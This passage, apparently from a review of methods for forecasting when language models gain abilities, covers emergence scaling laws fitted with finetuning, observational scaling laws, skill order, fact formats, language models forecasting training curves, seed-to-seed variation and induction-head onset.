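Larger models had already beaten chance on all four benchmarks by the time of these tests. Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer, for the programming benchmark APPS. Each APPS problem requires the model to write a program that passes a set of tests, and many of the problems come from coding competitions. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved two of the 5,000 test problems (0.04%), and the model with 70 billion solved eight (0.16%). The researchers treated all three as being at chance.

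They finetuned each model on the full training set and on two random samples at each of nine smaller sizes, down to 1/256 of the full set, for a total of 57 runs. They sampled whole problems and kept every available solution to each one. Finetuning moved the threshold towards weaker models, as it had on the easier benchmarks, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to simple tasks or small models.

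The law predicted a few-shot threshold of 1.361 nats, while the largest Llama 2 model has a loss of 1.5. Under their scaling law for the Llama 2 series, *L* = 1.594 / *N*^0.089 + 0.408 with *N* in billions of parameters, a loss of 1.361 corresponds to about 325 billion parameters. The table converts the ends of the two intervals to parameter counts in the same way. The last row, calculated from the formula, gives the range of true thresholds for which the forecast would be a success under the 0.1-nat rule.

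| | Threshold (nats) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast | 1.361 | 325 billion |
| 90% interval, sampling | 1.324–1.386 | 244–509 billion |
| 90% interval, bootstrapping | 1.285–1.393 | 225–830 billion |
| Range that would count as a success | 1.261–1.461 | 105 billion–1.1 trillion |

The 0.1-nat rule is very lenient at this scale. The forecast would have passed whether models had begun to solve APPS at 110 billion parameters or not until a trillion, and that difference would matter a lot to a company planning its next model.

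The forecast also extends further than the tests support. A model with 325 billion parameters, trained on as much text as the largest Llama 2, would need 4.6 times that model's compute, which is slightly more than the longest lead that worked on the other benchmarks. The upper ends of the two intervals correspond to about 7 and 12 times the compute, and every test forecast that far ahead failed. The fit also uses only three models. When the researchers fitted the law to three of the last six OpenLLaMA checkpoints, in three different combinations on each benchmark, 4 of the 12 forecasts missed by more than 0.1 nats.

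Nobody can check the APPS forecast directly, because it concerns a larger model trained on the same text as Llama 2, and Meta never released one. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, falls inside the predicted range of sizes but trained on different and far more text. Its score would be weak evidence about the forecast, since a change in training text can move the threshold. Snell and colleagues note that Meta reportedly had not optimised Llama 2's training text for programming, so even a modest increase in the share of code might have moved the threshold to a smaller model.

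### Later tests and related forecasts

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the four-benchmark test with other model families or on new benchmarks, so the evidence for the law's accuracy still comes from the group that proposed it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues confirmed on many other models that finetuning moves the threshold, but did not use the shift to forecast few-shot thresholds.

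Koh and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test when they compared their own score, rBridge, with alternatives that included finetuning. They finetuned checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and measured how well the resulting accuracy predicted that of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. They report that finetuned accuracy was among the weakest predictors, along with plain accuracy. This is evidence against using a finetuned score alone to predict a large model's score. It is less relevant to the emergence law, which uses many amounts of finetuning data to locate a threshold and doesn't try to predict how well a large model will do.

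Van Adrichem and colleagues use hints for much the same purpose as finetuning serves here, and they define hinting broadly enough to include adapting the model to the task. Across the model families and benchmarks they tested, the median forecast error was 4.3 percentage points, against 21 for an ordinary scaling law. They left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero on the original benchmark, because they considered the prediction trivial. Those cases matter to a forecaster looking for the first success, because they can reveal false alarms, in which the method predicts a rise that doesn't occur.

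*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests forecasts of emergence more strictly, by predicting when an ability will appear during the training of a very small model. The ability is induction, which means continuing a repeated passage by looking back at what followed it the first time. A simpler component, which attends to the previous token, usually forms first and serves as the warning sign. Howe trained 30 models that could learn induction and 15 that could not, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers.

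Howe used the successful runs to derive a rule that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 training steps after the warning sign, and publicly committed to it before training new models to test it. The interval contained the true time in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language, close to the intended 90%. The six new models that could not learn induction produced no false alarms.

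The rule still failed harder tests. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the warning sign appeared in all ten runs of models that could not learn induction. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the warning sign and the ability. Howe then replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that induction appears at about 1.19 times the training step of the warning sign. This version passed a further test on five new runs. Since compute is proportional to training steps, the lead is only a factor of about 1.2 in compute, shorter than any of the four that Snell and colleagues reported.

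Howe's models are tiny and researchers already understand the ability in detail, so these forecasts may not be as accurate on benchmarks like MMLU, though the testing methods could carry over. No one has tested the emergence law on a benchmark where larger models also fail, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. The law is poorly suited to such a benchmark because it always produces a threshold, and it can represent an ability that never emerges only by putting that threshold below any loss a model could reach.

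## Using evidence from other models and other tasks

If small models stay at chance on a task even after finetuning, a forecaster has no upward trend to extrapolate. But the same models may do better on easier tasks, and other developers' models may already do better on this one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combines both kinds of evidence, using about 100 public models instead of training new ones.

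### Observational scaling laws

Training compute is a poor scale for comparing models from different developers. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, scored 43.9% on MMLU. Llama-2-7B scored 43.8% with 72 times as much training compute. The researchers therefore replaced compute with a measure of capability calculated from each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks.

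A single number would lose too much information about a model's abilities. Phi-1.5 solved 34% of HumanEval's programming problems and Llama-2-7B solved 13%, but on HellaSwag, Llama-2-7B scored 78% and Phi-1.5 scored 64%. Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most between models, to 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The first sum, roughly an average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

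The method then has three formulas:

*S*ₖ = Σ γₖᵢ*B*ᵢ

*S*ₖ = θₖ log *C* + νₖ

accuracy = 1 − *h* / (1 + exp(−(α + Σ βₖ*S*ₖ)))

The first equation computes a model's component scores *S*ₖ from its benchmark results *B*ᵢ, with weights γ that are the same for all models. The second relates those components to training compute *C*, with constants θ and ν that differ between model families because some developers get more out of their compute. The third is an S-curve that converts the components into accuracy on the target task, with α and β fitted across all families. The constant *h* allows for an accuracy floor above zero, but in most fits it was 1, which puts the floor at zero.

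In an invented example with one component, model family X scores 1 on that component at 10²² FLOP and gains 1 point for every tenfold increase in compute. Family Y has better training text and scores half a point higher at the same compute. If Y's models begin to beat chance at a score of 2, which they reach at 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, then X's should do so at 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster can therefore use Y's results to predict X's threshold while every existing X model still performs at chance.

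### Forecasts for four emergent tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that and removed GSM8K from the eight benchmarks, since its problems already involve arithmetic.

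The forecasts followed the rise on all four tasks, with much smaller errors than S-curves based on compute or model size. The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted their performance well. When the researchers moved the cutoff so that the test group ranged from 60% to 5% of the models, forecasts from three components had a lower overall error than those from compute or size in seven of eight comparisons. The method was less accurate on a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

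Wu and Lo, who proposed Slice-and-Sandwich, object that fits like these usually include models that have already passed the threshold. Ruan and colleagues largely concede this when they describe their fitting models as "only slightly above random". They don't say how many had passed it, but their cutoffs and table of benchmark scores allow a rough check. The last column below uses the MMLU scores from that table. MMLU is not one of the target tasks, but it shows how many fairly capable models each group contained.

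| Target tasks | Compute cutoff (FLOP) | Models in the fit | Models above 35% on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling, Persian questions | 8.4 × 10²² | 47 | at least 10 |
| Subtraction, multiplication | 2.1 × 10²² | 30 | at least 2 |

The researchers lowered the arithmetic cutoff because too many of the original 47 models had nearly perfect scores, which made the forecast trivial. This removed 17 models and made the test much fairer. Both cutoffs are also below the thresholds that Wu and Lo use for arithmetic and Persian questions, so most of the models used for fitting were probably near chance, with a minority from efficient families above it.

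Without that minority, every model in the fit would be guessing, and the S-curve would have the same identification problem as one based on compute. On harder benchmarks, such as the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, Ruan and colleagues raised the cutoff to include more models with "non-trivial performance". A developer can therefore use the method to predict when its own models will gain an ability that others already have, but can't use it to predict when the first model anywhere will beat chance. The rules that Snell and colleagues set for their forecasts would exclude the method.

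### The larger model's other scores

The test forecasts also used the larger models' own results on the standard benchmarks, so someone had to train and test each model before applying the formula to it. Llama-3-70B was trained with 75 times as much compute as the cutoff, but its forecast did not have a 75-fold lead in the sense used for the finetuning forecasts. Ruan and colleagues added a clarification to this effect in July 2024.

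To forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to extrapolate its component scores from compute. This is feasible because the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family (*R*² above 0.9). But a small error in a score can correspond to a much larger error in compute. Between the Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, compute rises tenfold, while MMLU rises by 26 points and HellaSwag by less than 10. An error of 2 points therefore corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in compute on MMLU and 1.6 on HellaSwag, so benchmarks on which models are close to the ceiling give poor estimates of how much more compute is needed to reach a threshold.

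The method is more convincing when the model already exists and only the test is new or expensive. On AgentBench, which tests models as agents over many steps, Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores with a formula fitted to the weaker models. Programming ability had a large weight in that formula. On GSM8K, their forecasts based on 12 well-chosen models were about as good as those based on all 47, so a researcher with a new benchmark might not need to run it on many models.

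### The order in which skills appear

Models may also acquire skills in a fixed order. If so, when a model has acquired the skills that usually come just before the target, the target is probably next. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 short tasks in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). Of these tasks, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals. The other 38 combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

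They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints during training. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed level, 80% in the main comparison. They then ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and compared the rankings for all 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Every model learned copying early, followed by changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation.

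This is strikingly close agreement for models trained on different text, but it depends on how "learned" is defined. When the threshold was half or 80% of a model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. Liu and colleagues reasonably prefer the fixed threshold, because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score very early without being able to do the task.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its two component tasks. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. A forecaster therefore can't treat a model's failure on a component as proof that it will also fail the composite.

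The order in which a model learns tasks also doesn't show how much training separates them. Suppose one model learns three tasks after 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens, and another learns them after 10, 20 and 900 billion. The rank correlation is 1, but using the first model to predict when the second learns the third task would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of more than 20. Tasks that a model never learned also shared last place in its ranking, so the order among them is unknown. Tasks on which every small model is guessing belong to this group.

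### Predicting a new task in a known model

Liu and colleagues went further and predicted whole learning curves from the models' internal activity. For each task, they averaged a model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it answers. This gives a vector that represents the task. If two tasks' vectors are a distance *d* apart, their similarity is exp(−*d*²/2*s*²), where *s* sets how quickly similarity fades. The predicted accuracy on a new task at training step *t* is

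**k**ᵀ(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹**y**(*t*)

Here **y**(*t*) lists the accuracies on the known tasks at that step, **K** contains the similarities between known tasks, and **k** contains the similarities between the new task and each known one. **I** is the identity matrix, and the constant λ limits extreme weights. The new task's curve is a weighted sum of the known curves, and the weights depend on how similar the tasks' vectors are.

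The researchers left out each of 26 composite tasks in turn and predicted its curve from the rest. The average *R*² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. The error in points matters more for predicting when a model will cross a threshold. *R*² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so a forecast of half the true accuracy at every step would have an *R*² of 1. When the researchers predicted the curves from simple tasks alone, the *R*² for the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but its average error also rose, from 10 to 24 points.

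These are predictions about a new task in a known model, which is a different problem from forecasting a larger model, for two reasons:

- The task vectors come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so it must already solve the new task some of the time.
- The formula needs the other tasks' accuracies at the same step *t*. Nobody has these for a model that hasn't been trained.

The test also left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed. Most of these involved spelling words backwards, and accuracy on them stayed near zero throughout training. Including them would have shown whether the method predicts rises in accuracy that don't happen.

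A developer could still use these predictions to estimate how a finished model would have scored during training on a test that nobody ran at the time. To apply them to the next model, the developer would have to forecast all the other curves first and assume that similar tasks remain similar at the larger scale.

### One fact, several thresholds

Using evidence from other tasks relies on related tasks improving together. This should hold most easily for questions about the same fact in different formats. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six question formats through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A format counted as emerged once the model reliably answered correctly about at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

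| Format | Training step at emergence | Multiple of the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 | 1.0 |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 | 1.0 |
| Open question | 85,000 | 1.2 |
| Multiple choice, four options | 99,000 | 1.4 |
| Negated multiple choice, two options | 868,000 | 12.4 |
| Judging a statement true or false | only in a later stage, with long texts | – |

Checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart, so the gaps between the first four formats are only one or two checkpoints and could be partly noise. The gap between the fourth format and negated questions is far too large to be noise. Negated questions ask, for example, which of two cities is *not* the capital of France. A model that overlooks the "not" will choose Paris and score below chance. This is similar to the distractor tasks behind U-shaped scaling.

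Elhelo and colleagues also set a threshold well above chance. They rescaled the probability of the right answer so that guessing gives 0 and certainty gives 1, and required an average above 0.6. This corresponds to an average probability above 60% on open questions, 70% with four options and 80% with two. The first above-chance scores probably came earlier in every format, and the gaps between formats may have differed from those at the 0.6 threshold.

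Still, the results suggest that there is no single threshold for knowing a fact. If training compute is proportional to steps, a forecast based on sentence completion would be wrong by a factor of 12 in compute for negated questions, which is several times the longest lead at which the finetuning forecasts worked. The step counts come from one training run, so the same ratio may not hold between models of different sizes.

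A defender of single thresholds could reply that each format needs a skill of its own, such as handling negation. The model would then answer correctly as soon as it had both the fact and the skill:

emergence of the fact in a format = the later of (emergence of the fact elsewhere, emergence of the format)

With this rule, a forecaster could estimate one threshold for the fact and one for each format, then combine them. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether facts appeared by the time the rule predicts. The facts had not appeared by then in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, or in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model. Knowing a fact in one format and being competent in another was often not enough for the fact to appear in the second format.

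Sentence completion was a much better guide to other formats than multiple choice was. Of the facts a model knew through sentence completion, 62% to 94% appeared in other formats on time, depending on the format. For facts it knew through either kind of multiple choice, the range was only 3% to 42%. That range excludes true-or-false judgments, which emerged so late that most of these facts appeared there on time. The difference makes sense because picking an answer from a list takes less knowledge than producing it.

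The researchers also found a possible cause inside trained models. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of components whose removal would hurt accuracy on that combination and little else. In one test on countries' official languages, removing such a set cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89% and on anything else by at most 8%. Because the search was designed to find such sets, the result shows that partly separate sets exist, but the formats may still share components.

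A forecaster's definition of an ability should therefore include the format in which it is tested. Someone worried about what a model knows should forecast the format in which that knowledge appears first, because a multiple-choice benchmark may not show it until later. Someone who needs reliable answers to negated questions can't infer much from when the model could first complete the sentence.

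### Language models as forecasters

People who have trained many models can often guess how a run will continue. Language models have read many public training logs and might have learned some of this skill. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 682 real training runs. Each model saw the first 20% of a run's curve, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the curve at eight later points. The study compared the models with eight conventional forecasting methods.

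They measured skill against the simplest possible forecast, which repeats the last observed value:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error of repeating the last value)

The ratio is a geometric average over runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than repeating the last value scores 0. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the best method that only extrapolates the curve.

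| Type of run | Number of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 150 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Finetuning (loss) | 150 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 150 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public (mixed) | 232 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better, scoring 0.70 on pretraining and 0.43 on reinforcement learning. On smooth loss curves, the strongest language models are about as good as, or somewhat better than, a specialised program that has no information about the experiment. Their advantage is larger on noisy rewards, where the curve's shape is less informative, although Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15 there, worse than repeating the last value.

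In two other tests, some forecasters did no better than chance. In one, models had to match two finished curves to two sets of training settings. Three of nine models did no better than guessing, while the five strongest were right more than 80% of the time. In the other, Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasters could identify runs that were about to fail. Monitors built from two conventional forecasters ranked a failing run above a healthy one in 43% to 48% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The best language models reached 73% shortly before the failure, but only 61% to 67% when the failure was still a tenth of the run away.

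Adding the complete curves of three similar past runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. Letting the models work as agents with a programming environment and a literature search mostly made little difference.

The strongest models could also predict a change before it appeared in the curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the part of the run shown to the forecasting models. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the actual increase was 0.116.

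These forecasts are of loss or reward later in the same run, at most five times as far into training. None predicts the benchmark accuracy of a larger model, so none is a forecast of emergence. Better loss forecasts would help someone who already knows the loss, in nats, at which models begin to beat chance, but they wouldn't help find that threshold.

The study's closest test to emergence involves AI agents working on research problems. An agent's best score so far stays flat for long periods and then jumps, much like accuracy on an emergent task. When forecasting from the first 5% to 20% of a single agent's run, neither GPT-5.6 Sol (−0.11) nor Claude Opus 5 (−0.05) beat repeating the last value, and neither did the best-known curve fitter (−0.08). The language models often predicted gains on the flat stretches that did not happen. They did better when given several agents' runs on the same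 problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of the problems by remaining improvement then had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the true order.

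## Random variation between training runs

Two models of the same size, trained on the same text with the same settings, can turn out differently because their starting weights, and usually the order of the training text, are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. If some seeds produce a model that beats chance and others don't, the scale at which a series of models first succeeds is partly luck, but a forecast of the point of emergence assumes that a model family has only one such point. The intervals that Snell and colleagues gave for the emergence law don't account for this luck, because each of their models came from a single training run.

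### Two groups of runs

Scaling studies usually train one model per size, so they can't show how much the random seed matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on each of two tasks. For addition with the digits in reverse order, they used 200 seeds per size, trained on examples up to length 35 and tested on length 40. For counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size, trained on examples up to length 30 and tested on length 60.

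At many model sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group. As the addition models grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped once the high group was large enough. A researcher with one run per size will usually see a score close to the most common one, and so report a jump even though the odds of success rose gradually.

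The one real discontinuity was in addition, where highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. On the counting task, every one-layer model was nearly perfect at the lengths it had trained on but failed on longer sequences, however wide it was. A task can therefore have a minimum model size below which no run succeeds and a larger size at which most runs do. Studies with one run per size will tend to find only the larger size.

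The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token of each answer. This loss changes gradually if the token losses do, so the two groups are not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

Changes in the chance that a run succeeds can even produce a U-shaped curve. On the counting task, the average score first fell and then rose as four-layer models became wider. Among runs that scored at least 50%, the average rose throughout, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding. Wu and Lo propose a different explanation, distractor tasks, and a study with one run per size could not distinguish the two.

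### What one run per size can show

Suppose 20% of runs beat chance at one model size and 80% do at the next size up. On a four-option test, failed runs score 25%, while successful ones score 60% at the smaller size and 70% at the larger. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see one of four pairs of scores.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
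| Fails | Succeeds | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | A jump from 25% to 70% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | A smooth rise from 60% to 70% |
| Fails | Fails | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | A flat line at chance |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | A fall from 60% to 25% |

Averaged over many runs, the score would rise from 32% to 61%, which only 16% of these researchers would see as a smooth rise.

When models are trained at several sizes, random variation between runs also affects which size is the first to beat chance. Take five sizes, each using twice the compute of the one before, with success probabilities of 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. With one run at each size, the first success comes at the smallest size 5% of the time, and at the next four sizes 19%, 38%, 30% and 7% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew all five probabilities exactly could be only 87% sure that the first success would come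 at one of the middle three sizes. Those three sizes span a fourfold range of compute, about as much as the longest lead at which the finetuning forecasts worked.

A single failure is also weak evidence that a size is too small. If all *n* runs at some size fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 26% after ten failures and 45% after five. After one failure it is 95%, so the run has ruled out almost nothing.

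### Evidence from language models

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs. They took the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They repeated this up to 80 times for each mixture.

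When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0%. At 10%, some stayed near 0% and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already did so at 10%.

A score near 0% on a four-option test means that the model did not answer with one of the letters. The split is therefore mainly between runs that learned the answer format and runs that did not, and many runs in the better group were still guessing. Scoring only by comparing the probabilities of the four letters might have put both groups near 25%. The loss on the answers also split into two groups, while the ordinary training loss had a smooth distribution across seeds with a single peak.

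The comparison between sizes is harder to interpret, because the larger models went through the data five times and the smaller ones twice. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights, so the variation between them may be larger or smaller than it would be between models trained from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on a grammar task, with 80 seeds per setting. The model had to turn a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while a simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The training questions fitted both rules. With a training mixture that favored the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. The six-layer models did better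 on average, but the result of any one run was harder to predict.

The effect of the random seed in ordinary pretraining seems to depend on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between runs, even when only the initial weights changed and not the order of the data. Scores on HellaSwag, which improve from small scales onwards, were relatively stable.

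Averages over several tasks can vary even less between runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs that differed only in seed averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of benchmarks. This is reassuring for forecasting an average, but it is weak evidence about a single task near its threshold, because if a fifth of runs failed such a task, three runs would still all succeed about half the time.

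### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

The variation may come partly from the network's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to process each new one. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 public checkpoints.

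In their main task, the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8. They count the ability as having emerged once the model's most likely next token is 9. All ten runs learned this at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at widely different times among runs of the same size, and on average earlier in larger models.

Within each run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints, which were at most 1,000 training steps apart. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because a probability can change gradually. Baherwani and colleagues found similar behaviour on three other tasks: repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

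They then tested whether attention was what the earlier checkpoint lacked:

1. Give the same prompt to the checkpoints just before and just after the jump.
2. Copy one head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving its weights unchanged.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer, and repeat for every head.
4. Copy the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects at once.

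This recovered most of the missing performance, and copying more heads recovered even more. The earlier checkpoint could apparently use the right information once it attended to it.

The size of the recovery may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The sets of heads chosen for different prompts of the number task overlapped by 23% on average, against 5% expected by chance, so the heads are partly shared. The ability also emerged at different times for different prompts of the same task, so the score on a benchmark with many questions would rise less abruptly than the probability on a single prompt.

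To study why these patterns are hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one, each output bit was the parity of 8 out of 16 input bits. A network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. Learning was harder with longer inputs and faster with more attention heads. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so having more heads makes finding it more likely.

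This would explain how the odds of success could improve steadily with model size, without any threshold. If a model has a 50% chance of learning a pattern during training, and its heads learn independently, doubling the number of heads raises the chance to 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Four times as many heads would raise it to 94%. However, the copying test cannot forecast success, because it requires a checkpoint that already has the ability.

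### Forecasting when an ability appears within a run

Attempts to forecast the timing have focused on induction, the ability studied in Howe's experiments. Attention heads called induction heads perform it, and they rely on a simpler component called a previous-token head.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula that uses only settings chosen before training:

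tokens at onset = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*B* is the batch size, the number of text passages in each training step, and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 128 passages, it gives 170 million tokens but only 1,300 steps. Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, so this ability emerges during training without depending on scale.

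Predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986. Predictions for single runs can still have sizeable errors despite this high correlation, because the onsets cover a very wide range. But when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with two more seeds each, the onsets changed little. Induction seems to depend much less on the random seed than the tasks on which some runs never succeed.

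Other parts of the learning process also recur from run to run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks nine training runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a task involving a repeated name. All nine scored below chance for a time, but how far they fell varied. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%, with one run falling to 14.7% and another only to 36.3%.

A formula based on settings gives every seed the same forecast. Howe tried to predict the differences between seeds by watching for the previous-token head. Across the 30 runs that first tested the idea, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs developed this head in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training up to that point. Howe's forecast interval was 300 steps wide, while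 the earliest and latest runs were 1,750 steps apart.

The training loss ranked the runs as well as looking inside the network did, but it gave a median lead of only 50 steps, even with a cutoff chosen in hindsight. In the artificial language that had caused the false alarms, Howe removed all ten by raising the alarm only when the model's behaviour had also begun to improve. The median lead there was 1,900 steps with this rule.

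Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, offers a more general theory, borrowed from the way crystals begin to form. An ability needs several parts of the network to fall into place together, and the rate at which this happens is

rate = *N* × ν × σ(*c*) × exp(−β*K*) − *D*

*N* is the number of places in the network where the missing parts could form, such as uncommitted attention heads, and ν is how often attempts occur. σ(*c*) depends on *c*, the share of training data that is relevant. *K* is the number of parts that must form together, β is the penalty for each extra part, and *D* is the rate at which unfinished structures break down.

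The theory assumes that a model with all but one of the parts has almost none of the ability. Dong tested this by removing single parts from trained Pythia models. If each part contributed equally, 50% to 83% of the ability would have remained. In the 32 cases that could distinguish equal contributions from the theory's assumption, a median of 17% remained.

Dong's theory implies a roughly constant ratio between the time when induction appears and the time when the previous-token head appears. Dong estimated this ratio as 1.241 from five Pythia models and used it to forecast when induction would appear in six others. All six forecasts were within 25% of the true time, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was 1.244 in OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, and about 1.19 in Howe's much smaller models.

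These forecasts are a weaker test than the 5% suggests, because five of the six new models were versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed. Howe found that induction appeared between the same two neighbouring checkpoints, at 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, in all five Pythia models examined. Guessing the same time for every model might therefore have worked well too. Dong also tested only one run of each model, so the forecasts don't show that the theory can predict differences between seeds.

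Dong's own experiments on artificial tasks suggest that such differences grow with difficulty. With 60 seeds per setting, easy combinations of parts formed at nearly the same time in every run, with a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean. For the hardest combinations, the waiting time was close to exponential, which means that the time already waited doesn't help predict how much longer the combination will take to form. If the average wait were 10,000 steps, even a perfect theory could give only the odds of when such an ability would form, with a 90% interval from about 500 to 30,000 steps.

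### Whether some onsets are unpredictable in principle

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. They analysed a network with one attention layer that learns to copy the previous token in a random sequence. With softmax attention, which standard language models use, the network spread its attention evenly until it had about 300 training sequences. With slightly more data, it switched to copying and its loss dropped abruptly.

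Copying appeared abruptly because, mathematically, spreading attention evenly and copying are separate solutions, and copying becomes the better one only above a critical amount of data. Below that amount, the network shows no sign that copying is about to appear. Lavie and colleagues call the onset "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In a network with linear attention, a simpler variant, copying developed gradually, and a forecaster could have tracked it.

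Dong disputes this, calling the successful induction forecasts a direct counterexample both to Lavie and colleagues and to the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that timing is random. But the results are easier to reconcile than Dong suggests. Lavie and colleagues studied when a head that copies the previous token appears. Howe and Dong both use that head as a warning sign for induction, which depends on it, but neither forecasts when the head itself will appear. Its appearance could be unpredictable and still signal that induction is coming. The comparison is also indirect, because Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of training data, while the induction forecasts follow a single run over time.

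Lavie and colleagues also derived a formula for the critical amount of data that closely matched their experiments. For softmax attention, this amount grows roughly as *L*(ln *L*)², where *L* is the length of the sequence, so going from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples it. Someone who knows the mechanism well enough to do this calculation can therefore predict the jump, but watching the network alone is not enough.

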